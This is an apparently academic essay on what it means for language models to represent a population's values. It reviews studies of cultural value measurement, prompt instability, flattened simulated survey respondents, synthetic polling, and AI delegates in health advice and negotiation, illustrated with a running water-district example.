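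Wu and Bodhwani warn that their counts describe the works their search found and are not a census of the field. Their inclusion rules also make some gaps more likely, since a study that steers a model towards a philosophy has no population to compare it with. Still, the classification reflects what the field takes success to be. A study qualifies by comparing a model with people's judgments, and there is no category for studies of whether those people benefited from the model or had any say over it. Wu and Bodhwani see this limit, and they separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. They ask developers to state which they are doing.

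### A guarantee for groups that are large enough

Fish and colleagues set a standard that differs from all of these scores. They wanted to summarise a population's opinions in a short list of statements, and they adapted the principle behind proportional elections to decide which groups have a right to their own statement. If *n* people share *k* statements, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with enough in common deserves one.

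They call the formal version balanced justified representation. The method assigns each person to one statement on the list, with about *n*/*k* people to each. The list fails if there is a group *S* of at least *n*/*k* people, a statement *α* that could have been on the list, and a level of approval *θ* such that

*u*ᵢ(*α*) ≥ *θ* and *u*ᵢ(assigned statement) < *θ* for everyone *i* in *S*

where *u*ᵢ is how well person *i* thinks that a statement captures their view. In other words, no group that is large enough may be left with statements that all its members rate below some level when another statement would have brought all of them up to it.

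With five statements for the water district's 1,000 adults, a group needs 200 members to qualify. The 320 farmers who oppose the charge are a large enough group if they can agree on a statement. Suppose that at least 200 of them would rate "people who grow food should not pay for water" as an excellent summary of their view. A list that left all of those farmers with a statement they rated below excellent would break the guarantee. Distributional alignment gives them no such guarantee, because it only requires the model to answer no often enough. Overton alignment would include a statement for every reasonable view, even one held by ten people.

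The method builds the list one statement at a time. At each step, it looks for the statement and group of *n*/*k* people for which the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible. It adds that statement, sets those people aside and repeats the search with the rest. A language model writes the candidate statements and predicts how each person would rate them. Fish and colleagues prove that the list meets the guarantee if the model does both perfectly.

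Real models do not, so the researchers ran a trial. In August 2024, 100 Americans described their views on abortion, and the method used GPT-4o to produce five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each one so as to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write five statements directly from the first group's answers, and 78 people gave those statements one of the top two ratings.

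The margin is only six people, so a capable model may be able to achieve most of this success without the method. Choosing the best assignment after people had rated the statements also helped both lists. But the average rating across all ten statements was between "moderately" and "well", so people did not simply approve of everything they read.

The researchers could not prove that the list met the guarantee, because nobody can test every possible statement. Instead, they checked whether any statement from one list would have attracted a group that the other list neglected. The largest such group had five members for the method's list and nine for the simpler one, well short of the 20 needed to break the guarantee.

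This is still mainly a descriptive standard, because a good list portrays the population's opinions. But it gives groups grounds to object to the list, which none of the distances does. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on each other's statements alongside the model's, and that organisers reject the list if a participant's statement reveals a neglected group. The people concerned would then have some power to correct how the model had portrayed them, as the formalistic view requires.

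### What a perfect score would leave untested

If the water district's model passed all of these tests, it would match the spread of opinion in the town and on the farms, predict each resident's answer, and write summaries in which everyone recognises their own view. The descriptive case for it would be very strong but incomplete, because matching how often farmers say no does not show that the model represents their reasons. Spangher and colleagues compared models with real comments on draft regulations and, unusually, tested the arguments as well as the side taken.

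None of the scores measures whether the residents are better off, which is the main test on the substantive view. To measure that, researchers would have to follow farmers who took the model's advice and ask them afterwards whether the advice served their interests. They would also need to test responsiveness by checking whether the model changed after residents objected or changed their minds.

Under the symbolic view, evaluators would ask residents whether they regard the model as theirs. Under the formalistic view, evaluators would look outside the model, at a record of who chose it, who can dismiss it and what happens to complaints. A developer could easily publish that record next to the score.

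Audience conferral is harder to test in advance because it depends on how people treat the model once it is in use. The score itself may affect how they treat it. A council told that a model has a "representativeness" of 0.95 has a reason to trust it about farmers, and may invite fewer farmers to its meetings. Researchers could test for this effect by giving some officials the score and others a plain description of what it measures, then comparing how many farmers each group chooses to consult.

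## Whether population values can be measured, and how closely models match them

A score that compares a model with a population is only as accurate as the record of that population's values. The descriptive view assumes such a record is possible because people have values before anyone portrays them. Saward doubts this for groups because he thinks the will of a group depends partly on how someone portrays it.

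Political scientists have also disputed whether individuals hold coherent and stable political opinions. According to Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people form political opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold views that fit together. People's answers also change when interviewers ask again, which might mean that they had no real opinion. Christopher Achen and later scholars replied that part of this change comes from imprecise measurement. In one American survey that Bang and colleagues used, respondents answered 14 questions on matters such as climate and taxes, and most answered them again ten days later. They moved to the other side of the scale in only 8.1% of cases. Those answers are stable enough to measure, but their stability does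 not show that they combine into a single will.

Suppose the water district's model matches the farmers badly. The council's survey of farmers may have been poor. The model may give a different answer whenever someone rewords the question. Or it may answer consistently but portray every farmer as the same stubborn traditionalist. These failures need different remedies, but you can't distinguish them from a single score.

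### Values in four Asian countries

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure cultural values in unusual detail. Their dataset, Re³Culture, covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They screened participants by nationality, language, family background and sense of identity, and spread each sample across ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups. They aimed to capture the variety within each country rather than its exact proportions, so the data can't show, for example, what share of Japanese adults hold a particular value.

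Participants filled in two standard questionnaires, one of which measures ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and self-direction. They answered once for themselves and once for most people in their culture. They then chose realistic questions on topics such as family or work, ranked the values that mattered for the answer, and wrote a reply, which produced over 6,000 answers.

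On Schwartz's values, scored from 0 to 5, demographic groups within a country differed by 0.306 points per value, compared with 0.354 between countries. Older and younger Koreans, for example, may differ almost as much as Koreans and Japanese. Chance inflates the within-country figure because averages for small groups are less certain. But random samples of a country's participants, some as small as a fifth of the total, came closer to the country's full profile than single demographic groups did, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The random samples also came closer than the full samples from other countries. Nationality therefore matters, but a national average hides differences almost as large as those between countries.

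The questionnaires poorly predicted which values people put first in a concrete situation. When a participant ranked one value above another in a situation, Yao and colleagues checked whether that person's questionnaire put the two in the same order. It did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity received more of the total weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but about a third as much as self-direction on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

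The figure of 53% may be too low. The questionnaire has only about two questions per value, and the team used GPT-5.4 to sort the values that participants had chosen into Schwartz's ten. Errors in either the questionnaire scores or the sorting would push the figure towards 50%. Still, a developer who learns from a questionnaire that a farmer cares about tradition knows little about how she would weigh it against security when the wells are failing.

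People can give the same answer for different reasons. One participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first stressed accuracy, while the second stressed public safety and social order. They might disagree about a true report that could cause a panic, and a model that had learned only their shared answer could not predict that disagreement.

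Asking people to choose between two replies reveals even less about their values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons 200 users in an earlier dataset gave for such choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, so a model trained on choices like these would mostly learn to be helpful.

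Saward's doubts apply to Re³Culture too. Language models filtered the pool of questions before participants saw it, and one filter kept questions on which models playing different cultures gave clearly different answers. If Koreans and Japanese disagree on a question but the models playing them gave similar answers, the filter could have removed it. Participants then chose the questions they found important, distinctive and realistic, which gave them some say in how their cultures were portrayed, but they could choose only from the questions that remained.

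### What people value and what they think others value

Participants' own values resembled, but did not match, the values they attributed to their culture. A Korean may believe that most Koreans put family duty first without doing so herself. If this is true of many Koreans, a model trained on what people say about "Korean values" will misrepresent the values Koreans themselves hold.

The descriptive view favours people's own values, but perceived values are also useful. A newcomer wondering whether leaving a family dinner early will cause offence needs to know what people think is expected. Developers should decide which of the two a model is meant to represent, and Yao and colleagues complain that existing datasets do not distinguish them.

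Current models seem to reflect the values people perceive in their community better than the values people hold themselves. The team asked models including GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 to answer as members of each culture. They also tested models built in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and 22 versions of a Qwen model they had trained on cultural data. Telling a model which culture or person to play improved the match on Schwartz's questionnaire, but random samples of real people still matched substantially better. In nearly every culture, the simulated people were closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants themselves valued. The simulated people also resembled adults under 45 more than older ones, and in Singapore they resembled Chinese, Malay and Indian participants more than Eurasian ones. On the concrete questions, role-play did not reliably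 improve the match.

A study of climate opinion in 125 countries also suggests that models have learned a good deal about what people believe about one another. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's estimates of how many of their fellow citizens would give money to fight climate change. Claude's predictions were off by about 5 percentage points when the prompt included the share who were actually willing. When the prompt gave only the country's name, Claude's and Llama's predictions were off by 7 to 8 points. The survey was public before developers trained some of the models, so some of this accuracy may come from memorized results.

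In their blind test, Agarwal and colleagues asked Indian and Japanese evaluators which reply was more typical of their country. The results therefore show that the trained model matched the evaluators' beliefs about their compatriots, which may differ from what those compatriots value.

### Forty values from 205 respondents

Many projects base their target on much less data than Re³Culture does. *LKValues* drew up 51 candidate values for Sri Lanka and tested them in an online public survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English, which received 205 valid responses in 30 days. It kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed, and used them to produce about 150,000 training examples and a 1,000-question test.

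With 205 respondents, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, even if the sample is random. A value with 53% support could therefore be a minority value in the country. The cut-off also treats a value with narrow majority support as a rule, because every training example presents its value as something the situation supports. The researchers say the list is not a complete catalogue of Sri Lankan values, and argue that a stricter threshold would have removed values that are widely held but vary between regions and religions. That is a fair reason to include a value, but the target leaves out the Sri Lankans who rejected it, so a model could score perfectly on the test without representing them.

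### The same model asked in different ways

Even when a population's values are well measured, a model may fail to match them because its own answers are unstable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. An evaluator could therefore shift a model's apparent values by more than a typical difference between countries without changing the meaning of a question.

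Omitting a neutral option can also make a model appear to have a preference. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they made GPT-4o choose between countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it every time.

They also tried to steer the models towards each country's answers. With one standard prompt, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An automatically improved prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. On those figures, a random foreign country would have been a better guide to Indian opinion than a model told to answer as an Indian. Part of the gap may arise because a model has to pick one option, even when a country's average falls between two.

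The way researchers prompt a model and select its answers can change whether it appears to match a population. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech. He measured the squared distance between average answers, which was 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. When Mistral, a French model, gave its reasons first and Libovický sampled many of its answers, its distance from Americans was 0.022, similar to the gap between two Western countries. When he took only the most likely response, the distance was 0.188, more than twice the gap between Germany and Iran.

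These experiments used models that are now old or small. Newer results are more mixed. Wedgwood and colleagues found that translating a question moved GPT-5.4's answers by an average of 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that movement may be ordinary variation, because they recorded only one answer per question in each condition. By contrast, when Bang and colleagues simulated Americans with Google's Gemma 4, the simulated people mostly changed sides less often than real people do. Rewording the questions made them somewhat less consistent, but the best version was still about as consistent as human respondents. Instability may therefore be declining, at least when the prompt describes a particular person.

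### Topics and countries that models match well

Wedgwood and colleagues also measured how much closer a model's answers came to a country's survey answers when they asked it to predict how someone there would answer. GPT-5.4's average gain was 0.073, with larger gains of 0.187 on religion and science and 0.111 on work and economic fairness. All four models did best on how religious a country is. They did much worse on trust in institutions and on democracy, where Qwen's predictions were slightly further from people's answers than its default answers were.

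GPT-5.4 correctly placed Arab countries well above the world average for religiosity and China well below it. But it greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions, failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents report, and placed several low-trust countries too close to the middle. It also overestimated how optimistic Argentinians and Colombians are about science. These errors would matter to the water district's council, which already knows that farmers are conservative and wants to know whether they trust its hydrologists.

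The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, whose values differ from the models' defaults in several obvious ways. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen's answers moved further from people's in all three. The models' defaults were presumably already closer to these countries' values, so there was less to gain. Even so, Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, well-known contrasts better than fine distinctions between similar countries.

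Building a model for a region did not solve the problem. Jais, an Arabic model, moved slightly away from Arab respondents when asked to predict their answers (−0.022), while the four large general models moved closer, by 0.036 to 0.121. Airavata, a Hindi model, moved 0.031 closer to Indian respondents, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4. Both local models are small, so size may explain the difference better than origin. Czolgowski and Iyasele found a poor match between Qwen and Chinese respondents, but this is also weak evidence about origin because it rests on a single question about the importance of God.

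### Too little disagreement

A model can answer consistently, get a country's averages roughly right, and still give every simulated person the same opinions. Bang and colleagues tested this by giving current models (GPT-6.1-Sol, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4) the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents and asking each model to answer as those people would. The table compares the simulated public with the real one on the survey about climate, taxes and similar issues. A value of 1 would mean the two were alike.

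| | GPT-6.1-Sol | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 4.65 | 2.80 | 1.73 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 2.23 | 1.76 | 1.84 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 7.56 | 4.30 | 3.18 |

Among the Americans GPT-6.1-Sol simulated, views on climate policy largely predicted views on veterans' care, and almost everyone followed the party line. It was the most capable of the three models, but its simulated public was the least realistic. It answered all the questions for a person at once, which may have encouraged it to make the answers agree. But the other two models answered each question separately and had the same fault, so this can't be the only cause.

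The usual remedies for stereotyped answers mostly replace the stereotypes with random variation. Bang and colleagues tried making the answers more random, telling the model that people hold mixed views, and inventing life stories for the simulated people. With Qwen, the answers became less uniform, but the simulated people changed sides in 15% to 18% of cases, about twice as often as real respondents.

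Giving each simulated person lasting quirks worked better. One strong Democrat, for example, rarely follows politics and is a little more conservative than other Democrats on climate. Qwen's simulated people then changed sides in 7.4% of cases, and their answers on unrelated issues were about as loosely connected as real people's. But the overall pattern of correlations still differed more from the human one than two human samples did from each other. The method also used real survey totals for each party to correct the answers, so it adds realism to a survey but does not replace one. With GPT-6.1-Sol, just asking for diversity worked better than adding quirks in one of two comparisons.

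The simulated people were also too easily swayed. In an experiment with news stories, real respondents' views on the story's topic moved by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The views of Qwen's simulated people moved by 0.64, or by 0.39 to 0.48 with the added quirks. A council that tried out a public meeting on a simulated district would probably expect the hydrologists to change far more minds than they really would.

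Training a model on survey answers can make its answers even more uniform. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on answers from 14 countries in the World Values Survey. They had the models answer as particular people, such as a teacher in China, and scored how closely the answers matched those of real respondents. All six improved, by about 2 to 12 points out of 100. They also measured how much the answers differed between people from different countries. Real people scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 after it. One version of Gemma 2 scored 0.5 after training, meaning it gave almost the same answers for everyone.

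A model can improve its match in this way because the majority's answer is often the best single guess about anyone. Zhang, Xu and Zhang found that real respondents used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7. But the models did not always choose the majority's answer. Asked how far they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. The researchers interpret this as choosing a safe middle option. That can't be the whole explanation, because always answering "somewhat" would have scored better.

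The study covers one training method and models with at most 9 billion parameters, trained on data from 20 people per country. Methods that reward a model for reproducing the full spread of answers might preserve more disagreement. But other evidence is consistent with the study's findings. Bang and colleagues report that *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) could not reproduce the correlations in the World Values Survey by prompting or by training. Libovický found that the Mistral set-up with the best average match to Americans gave answers that were far more strongly correlated with one another than people's are. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the values models attributed to different countries all clustered near the middle of the scales.

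Models also vary little when nobody asks them to play a role. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents on Schwartz's ten values, using 150,000 queries per model. Most models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Of 21 models examined more closely, 11 varied less from answer to answer than people within any country varied from one another. Some of the distance between models and countries may come from the method, since the models responded to designed scenarios and the people to a survey. A model with a narrow default stance represents a nation's range of values poorly, though that narrowness is not a fault in an adviser.

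Portraying a group's members as alike can harm people as well as mislead researchers. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, compared four models with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities and found that the models misportrayed groups and understated the differences among their members. The paper also warns that prompting a model with only an identity treats that identity as the source of a person's opinions.

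### What each failure means for representation

If the survey is poor, a descriptive model will reproduce its errors, and matching the survey more closely will make the model worse. A delegate will carry out instructions that people never gave. A trustee depends less on the survey, since the water table is the same whatever the farmers said, but without accurate survey data it can't identify which of its decisions need justifying to them. A symbol needs no survey. Larger samples, repeated interviews and questions about concrete situations could correct much of the survey error, and might show that questionnaires predict people's priorities correctly more than 53% of the time. They are unlikely to eliminate the differences within countries, because those are probably real.

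If a model's answers are unstable, the descriptive view has no single set of answers to compare with the population's. Instability is also a serious problem for the formalistic view, because residents who approve a model after seeing its answers to one set of questions do not know how it will answer the same questions worded differently. As a delegate, the model could also cast different votes for two farmers with the same opinion. Instability is the failure that better models are most likely to overcome. Researchers could repeat Khan and colleagues' experiments on current models at little cost. Large shifts from reversing the options would be much more worrying now than they were in GPT-4o.

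Consistent stereotypes are harder to detect. They can fit the district's totals while misrepresenting the 80 farmers who support the charge, and a trustee that relies on them will overlook what those farmers need. They also make it easier for a model to become a spokesperson by audience conferral, because officials who ask twice get the same answer, which matches what they already believed about farmers. Even the farmers may think it describes their neighbours accurately, so their approval of the model as a symbol would not expose the error. The results for GPT-6.1-Sol suggest that greater capability alone will not remove stereotypes, although training aimed at the differences between people might.

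Better data would not fully answer Saward's objection. Someone still has to decide whether a model of Japan should match what people value or what they think others value, which situations count, and whether the Korean family in Osaka belongs in the sample. Researchers can accurately measure the result of each choice, but they can't use people's answers to determine which choice is right, because they have to choose before they ask anyone a question.

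## Which notion fits which use

Developers often can decide whether a model should copy survey answers by considering its purpose, which the answers alone can't tell them. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) similarly argues that researchers using simulated respondents should start from the intended use and then check which properties of a real survey the simulated sample reproduces. To choose between the views of representation, a developer can ask what the model should represent, who will rely on it, who would be harmed by its mistakes, and whether the people represented can object.

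### Simulated survey respondents

In 1960, John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign used the "People Machine", a computer simulation by the Simulmatics Corporation. The company pooled opinion polls to sort American voters into 480 types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female", and estimated how each type would react if Kennedy took a stronger position on civil rights. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (Simmons and Hare, 2023) retells this story and explains why the idea is attractive again. Many telephone surveys, even those by respected organisations, now get answers from fewer than one in ten people, so it is hard to survey enough members of small groups.

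Companies now sell a version based on language models. They give a model a description of a person, have it answer a questionnaire as that person would, and repeat this for hundreds of others. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) lists opinion research, market research and testing draft questionnaires among the uses of these "silicon samples". Esomar, an international association of market researchers, issued advice for buyers in 2025. Karpas (2026) reports in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* that political campaigns are another likely market.

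The descriptive view should govern this use, because the client wants to know what people would say, including their mistakes and prejudices. A simulator that improves on their answers is useless. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), Garzón, Baron and colleagues, most of them from the insurer AXA, used a small Qwen model to simulate Europeans over 50. One survey question was what €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. When the prompt contained only facts such as a person's age, income and education, the model correctly answered €2,420 nearly every time. About 58% of its answers would have had to change to match those of the real people. Adding about 175 of each person's other survey answers to the prompt lowered the figure to 37%, but the simulated people were still too good at arithmetic. An insurer that relied on these answers might leave the explanation of compound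 interest out of its pension leaflets.

*Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a test by Verasight, which used GPT-6 Sol to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 US states. The company ran the simulation five weeks before the vote, so the model could not have memorised the results. Its forecasts missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day, using an average that gives extra weight to large errors. The simulation picked 9 of the 14 winners and the polls picked 10. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and 14 races are too few to show a reliable difference. However, the simulation also had help from real data, because the company had matched the simulated voters to the results of the 2024 election.

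Simulated voters in that test understated the differences between demographic groups. The Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors about Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found that the simulated respondents instead exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal. Because the two tests found opposite biases, a buyer of simulated surveys can't correct for one known bias.

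Simulated respondents match real ones more closely on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Market researchers have reported better results. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 people who had said how willing they were to buy personal-care products, and that the method reached about 90% of the reliability of the human surveys. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which comes from a research programme that includes the vendor Artificial Societies, warns that agreement with survey answers can't show whether a simulation predicts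 what people do.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, offer buyers a measure that is easier to interpret than a distance between 0 and 1. They ask how many randomly chosen people would produce an equally accurate estimate:

*r* = *V* / *G*

*G* is the simulator's average squared error, *V* is the average variance of one person's answer, and *r* is the number of random respondents who would match the simulator's accuracy. On 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen models were as accurate as samples of between 6 and 23 respondents. In the water district, 56% of residents support the charge. A random sample of 23 residents would typically miss that figure by about 10 percentage points, so a simulator with the same accuracy could easily report that most residents oppose the charge.

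On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49, partly because most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe. Combining all sixteen models barely helped, because they shared most of their errors. Together they were worth 25 respondents on the older surveys. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time, so a client can't check one model by asking another.

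Real answers helped far more. In weekly American polls, the strongest model's unaided estimates of a demographic or political group's opinions were about as accurate as polling 27 members of that group. When Bang and colleagues put the whole population's result in the prompt, the estimates were about as accurate as polling 163. Gudiño-Rosero found, in data from Brazil, that a random sample plus a model's predictions gave a better estimate of a population's preferences than the sample alone. The council could therefore survey the whole district properly and use a model to estimate the views of small groups within it. It should be more careful about using a model to estimate the views of people who write little online. In the African and Latin American surveys, even the best model was only as accurate as polling 13 to 17 people.

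A vendor that claims to represent a population should test its simulator on new questions, on each group separately, and on combinations of answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) shows that the last test matters, because simulated people can match the totals for every question while giving combinations of answers that no real person gives. The paper uses a second human sample as its benchmark because even two good samples of the same population differ a little.

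People whose opinions are simulated usually never learn of it, so they can't object. Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that the Pew Research Center does not publish simulated opinion. Pew also argues that asking real people is part of the point of polling, however well AI learns to imitate them. This is a reason to keep some interviews even if simulators become accurate. A farmer who answers a survey can also tell a council something it had not thought to ask about.

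### A general assistant in many countries

A company may offer the same assistant in Cairo, Jakarta and Copenhagen. Suppose a woman in a country where most people think men have a stronger right to scarce jobs asks it whether she should give up hers. If the assistant answers as people in her country would, it will usually tell her to resign. She alone would bear the consequences, and she may have asked because she already knows what her neighbours think.

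On contested questions like hers, the assistant should follow the descriptive view, but represent the range of views rather than their proportions, as Overton alignment aims to do. It could explain why many people in her country would want her to resign, why others there disagree, and how the law applies to her job. It should present the law and other facts as facts, not as opinions to balance. She can correct the assistant if it misunderstands her, but the people whose views it describes are not in the conversation, so developers have to check the descriptions with them beforehand.

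OpenAI's 2025 consultation in 19 countries is the nearest thing to a test of whether ChatGPT presents a country's range of views. English-reading participants mostly agreed with how a model ranked answers, but that does not show whether a user in Jakarta sees the main Indonesian views on a question. OvertonBench came closer to measuring this, though only with Americans. Developers would need to run such a test in each country, with people who disagree with one another, before claiming to present that country's views.

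The typical failure is a default stance that looks neutral. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) examined the internal activity of three older open models and found that they mostly treated people as independent individuals when a scenario did not mention anyone's social role. In its example, a student, a teacher and a principal have different responsibilities after a fight at school and need different advice. The models are too old to provide much evidence about current assistants, but the example shows a gap in tests that only count opinions. An assistant could list six opinions about caring for an elderly parent but treat every one as a personal preference, leaving out what many users think an eldest son owes his family.

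### A health adviser for one community

Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Around Stigma*, built a chatbot about menstrual health for women at public colleges in Lahore, Pakistan. They cite earlier research in which nearly 30% of respondents considered menstruation a curse from God. If the chatbot sampled its answers in proportion to opinion, about 30 of every 100 women who asked what menstruation is would read that it is a curse. The chatbot would score perfectly on distributional alignment without helping those women learn whether their pain needed treatment.

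For medical advice, the substantive view should take priority, because the patient relies on the advice and suffers if it is wrong. Pitkin's requirement of responsiveness matters too. Thirty students took part in workshops before the team built the chatbot, and they influenced how it reached them. It ran on WhatsApp, which students could use through cheap data plans, and it understood Urdu written in Latin letters, as the students write it to friends. A gynaecologist, rather than the students, selected the medical information.

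Thirteen women used the chatbot for two weeks and sent 403 messages. They questioned taboos, and some became concerned about symptoms that others had dismissed as "normal". They often checked its answers with other people or on Google, which gave them some protection against errors. The chatbot dealt less well with local health beliefs. With so few users and no comparison group, the trial can't show that anyone's health improved. Showing that would take a larger study that followed women's symptoms and treatment.

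People's preferences are a poor substitute for such evidence. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested four chatbot designs with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. All four gave the same health content, but one told stories about other health workers, one wrote formally for the health department, one described what most health workers do, and one was neutral. Participants liked the stories best, but often trusted that version even when its advice was wrong. They liked the official voice least, but it made them pause and check, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. The differences grew when official guidance clashed with conditions in the villages.

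A familiar voice can also lead people to use a training tool to speak for a population. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes a chatbot that played a villager so that health workers could practise difficult conversations. Two of the 20 participants suggested playing its voice to relatives who were resisting medical advice. The relatives would then hear a simulated villager speak for people like them, and would have no way to question where its opinions came from.

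### Advice without representation

Some advice may not need to represent anyone's values. A doctor in Lahore does not represent Pakistan when she explains a diagnosis. She should be right, speak clearly and respect her patient's decision. On this view, the same is true of an assistant that explains a tax form or a medicine's side effects, and asking whose values it represents only distracts from whether it is accurate.

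A trial on the Google Health App shows how a chatbot can fit advice to a person without reference to any population. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers invited 5,960 American adults to join a study of chatbots that help people prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated two versions that followed a structured plan as more comprehensive than a plain chatbot, better suited to each patient's health, and similarly safe. People who used the structured versions also felt better prepared. The survey came straight after the conversation, so it did not measure whether the appointments went better.

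Critics can reply that even an accurate adviser has to decide what to mention first and how cautious to be. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot. Access changed what they knew and what they asked of their doctors. The direction of these changes reflected the defensive caution that developers had trained into the chatbot, and a health system might have wanted something different.

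Those choices make the developer responsible for the advice without making the chatbot anyone's representative. A company can say "this is our advice, and these are our sources" without claiming to speak for a nation, and users can hold the company to that statement. This position is convincing for questions of fact and for personal advice based on what the user wants. It is incomplete for the woman deciding whether to leave her job, because she also needs to understand how people disagree, and describing that disagreement fairly is a modest form of representation.

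### Submissions and negotiations

Suppose the water district's farmers' association has a model write its response to a draft bylaw. Officials will treat the text as the association's position, and the farmers will bear the consequences of any mistake. The formalistic view should apply here, because submitting the response is an act of the association, and predicting farmers' opinions, even perfectly, doesn't authorize a model to submit it. The model should work as a delegate. The board decides the position, the model drafts the text, and the board approves it before it is submitted.

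Evidence that "this is what the farmers say" would be a record of the board's instructions and approval, and a check that members recognise their own reasons in the text. The board should give its members' letters to the model, since Spangher and colleagues found that real comments helped models more than being told which group to imitate. In a typical failure, a busy board would approve a fluent legal text because it sounds professional, even though it omits the farmers' main complaint.

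Negotiation is harder because the other side makes offers that nobody foresaw, and the board can't approve every reply. The model has to represent how much the farmers care about each part of a deal. Suppose they would rather have a 5% discount and a bill after the harvest than a 15% discount and a bill in June. A model that puts most of the weight on the discount would accept the wrong offer, even if its choices had matched the farmers' on every offer where discount and billing date did not conflict.

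Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, developed a test that could detect this. They estimated how much weight an organisation's past decisions gave to each feature of a case, did the same for a language model's decisions, and compared the two sets of weights. In old German credit records, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%. Their accuracy was still similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%, because half of the test cases were good risks. Both were close to guessing, but accuracy alone would not have shown that DeepSeek-v3.2 would turn away nearly every applicant.

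The farmers' board could choose between pairs of invented deals, have the model do the same, and compare the weights their choices imply before negotiations began. It could then authorise the model to bargain within fixed limits, while keeping the right to reject the final deal. The board should also know how the model is set up, since experiments with personal agents suggest that wordier and less cooperative ones get more for their clients.

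### A statement for a divided assembly

A citizens' assembly on the charge might ask a model to turn two days of argument into one statement. Its members read the draft first and can reject it. The public will later read the statement as the assembly's view, so it will harm any group it misrepresents.

The descriptive view should govern the drafting. The text should state each sizeable group's position in words that group accepts, much as the guarantee for large groups in *Generative Social Choice* requires. The assembly can give the result authority by voting on it. A model that acted as a trustee would do harm here, because if it judged the charge necessary and softened the farmers' objections, the council would read about a consensus that did not exist. To support the claim that a draft is fair, organisers should publish each group's ratings separately.

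In the study of Swiss political parties, Gudiño-Rosero built agents for individual lawmakers from their parliamentary records and had agents from the same party write joint statements. One aim was to test whether the statements covered more of the party's internal views than its official communications did. Wide coverage is useful in a first draft but could be a fault in a party's final statement, because the members may have voted to leave out the losing view. Once a group has decided by its own rules, the formalistic view should apply.

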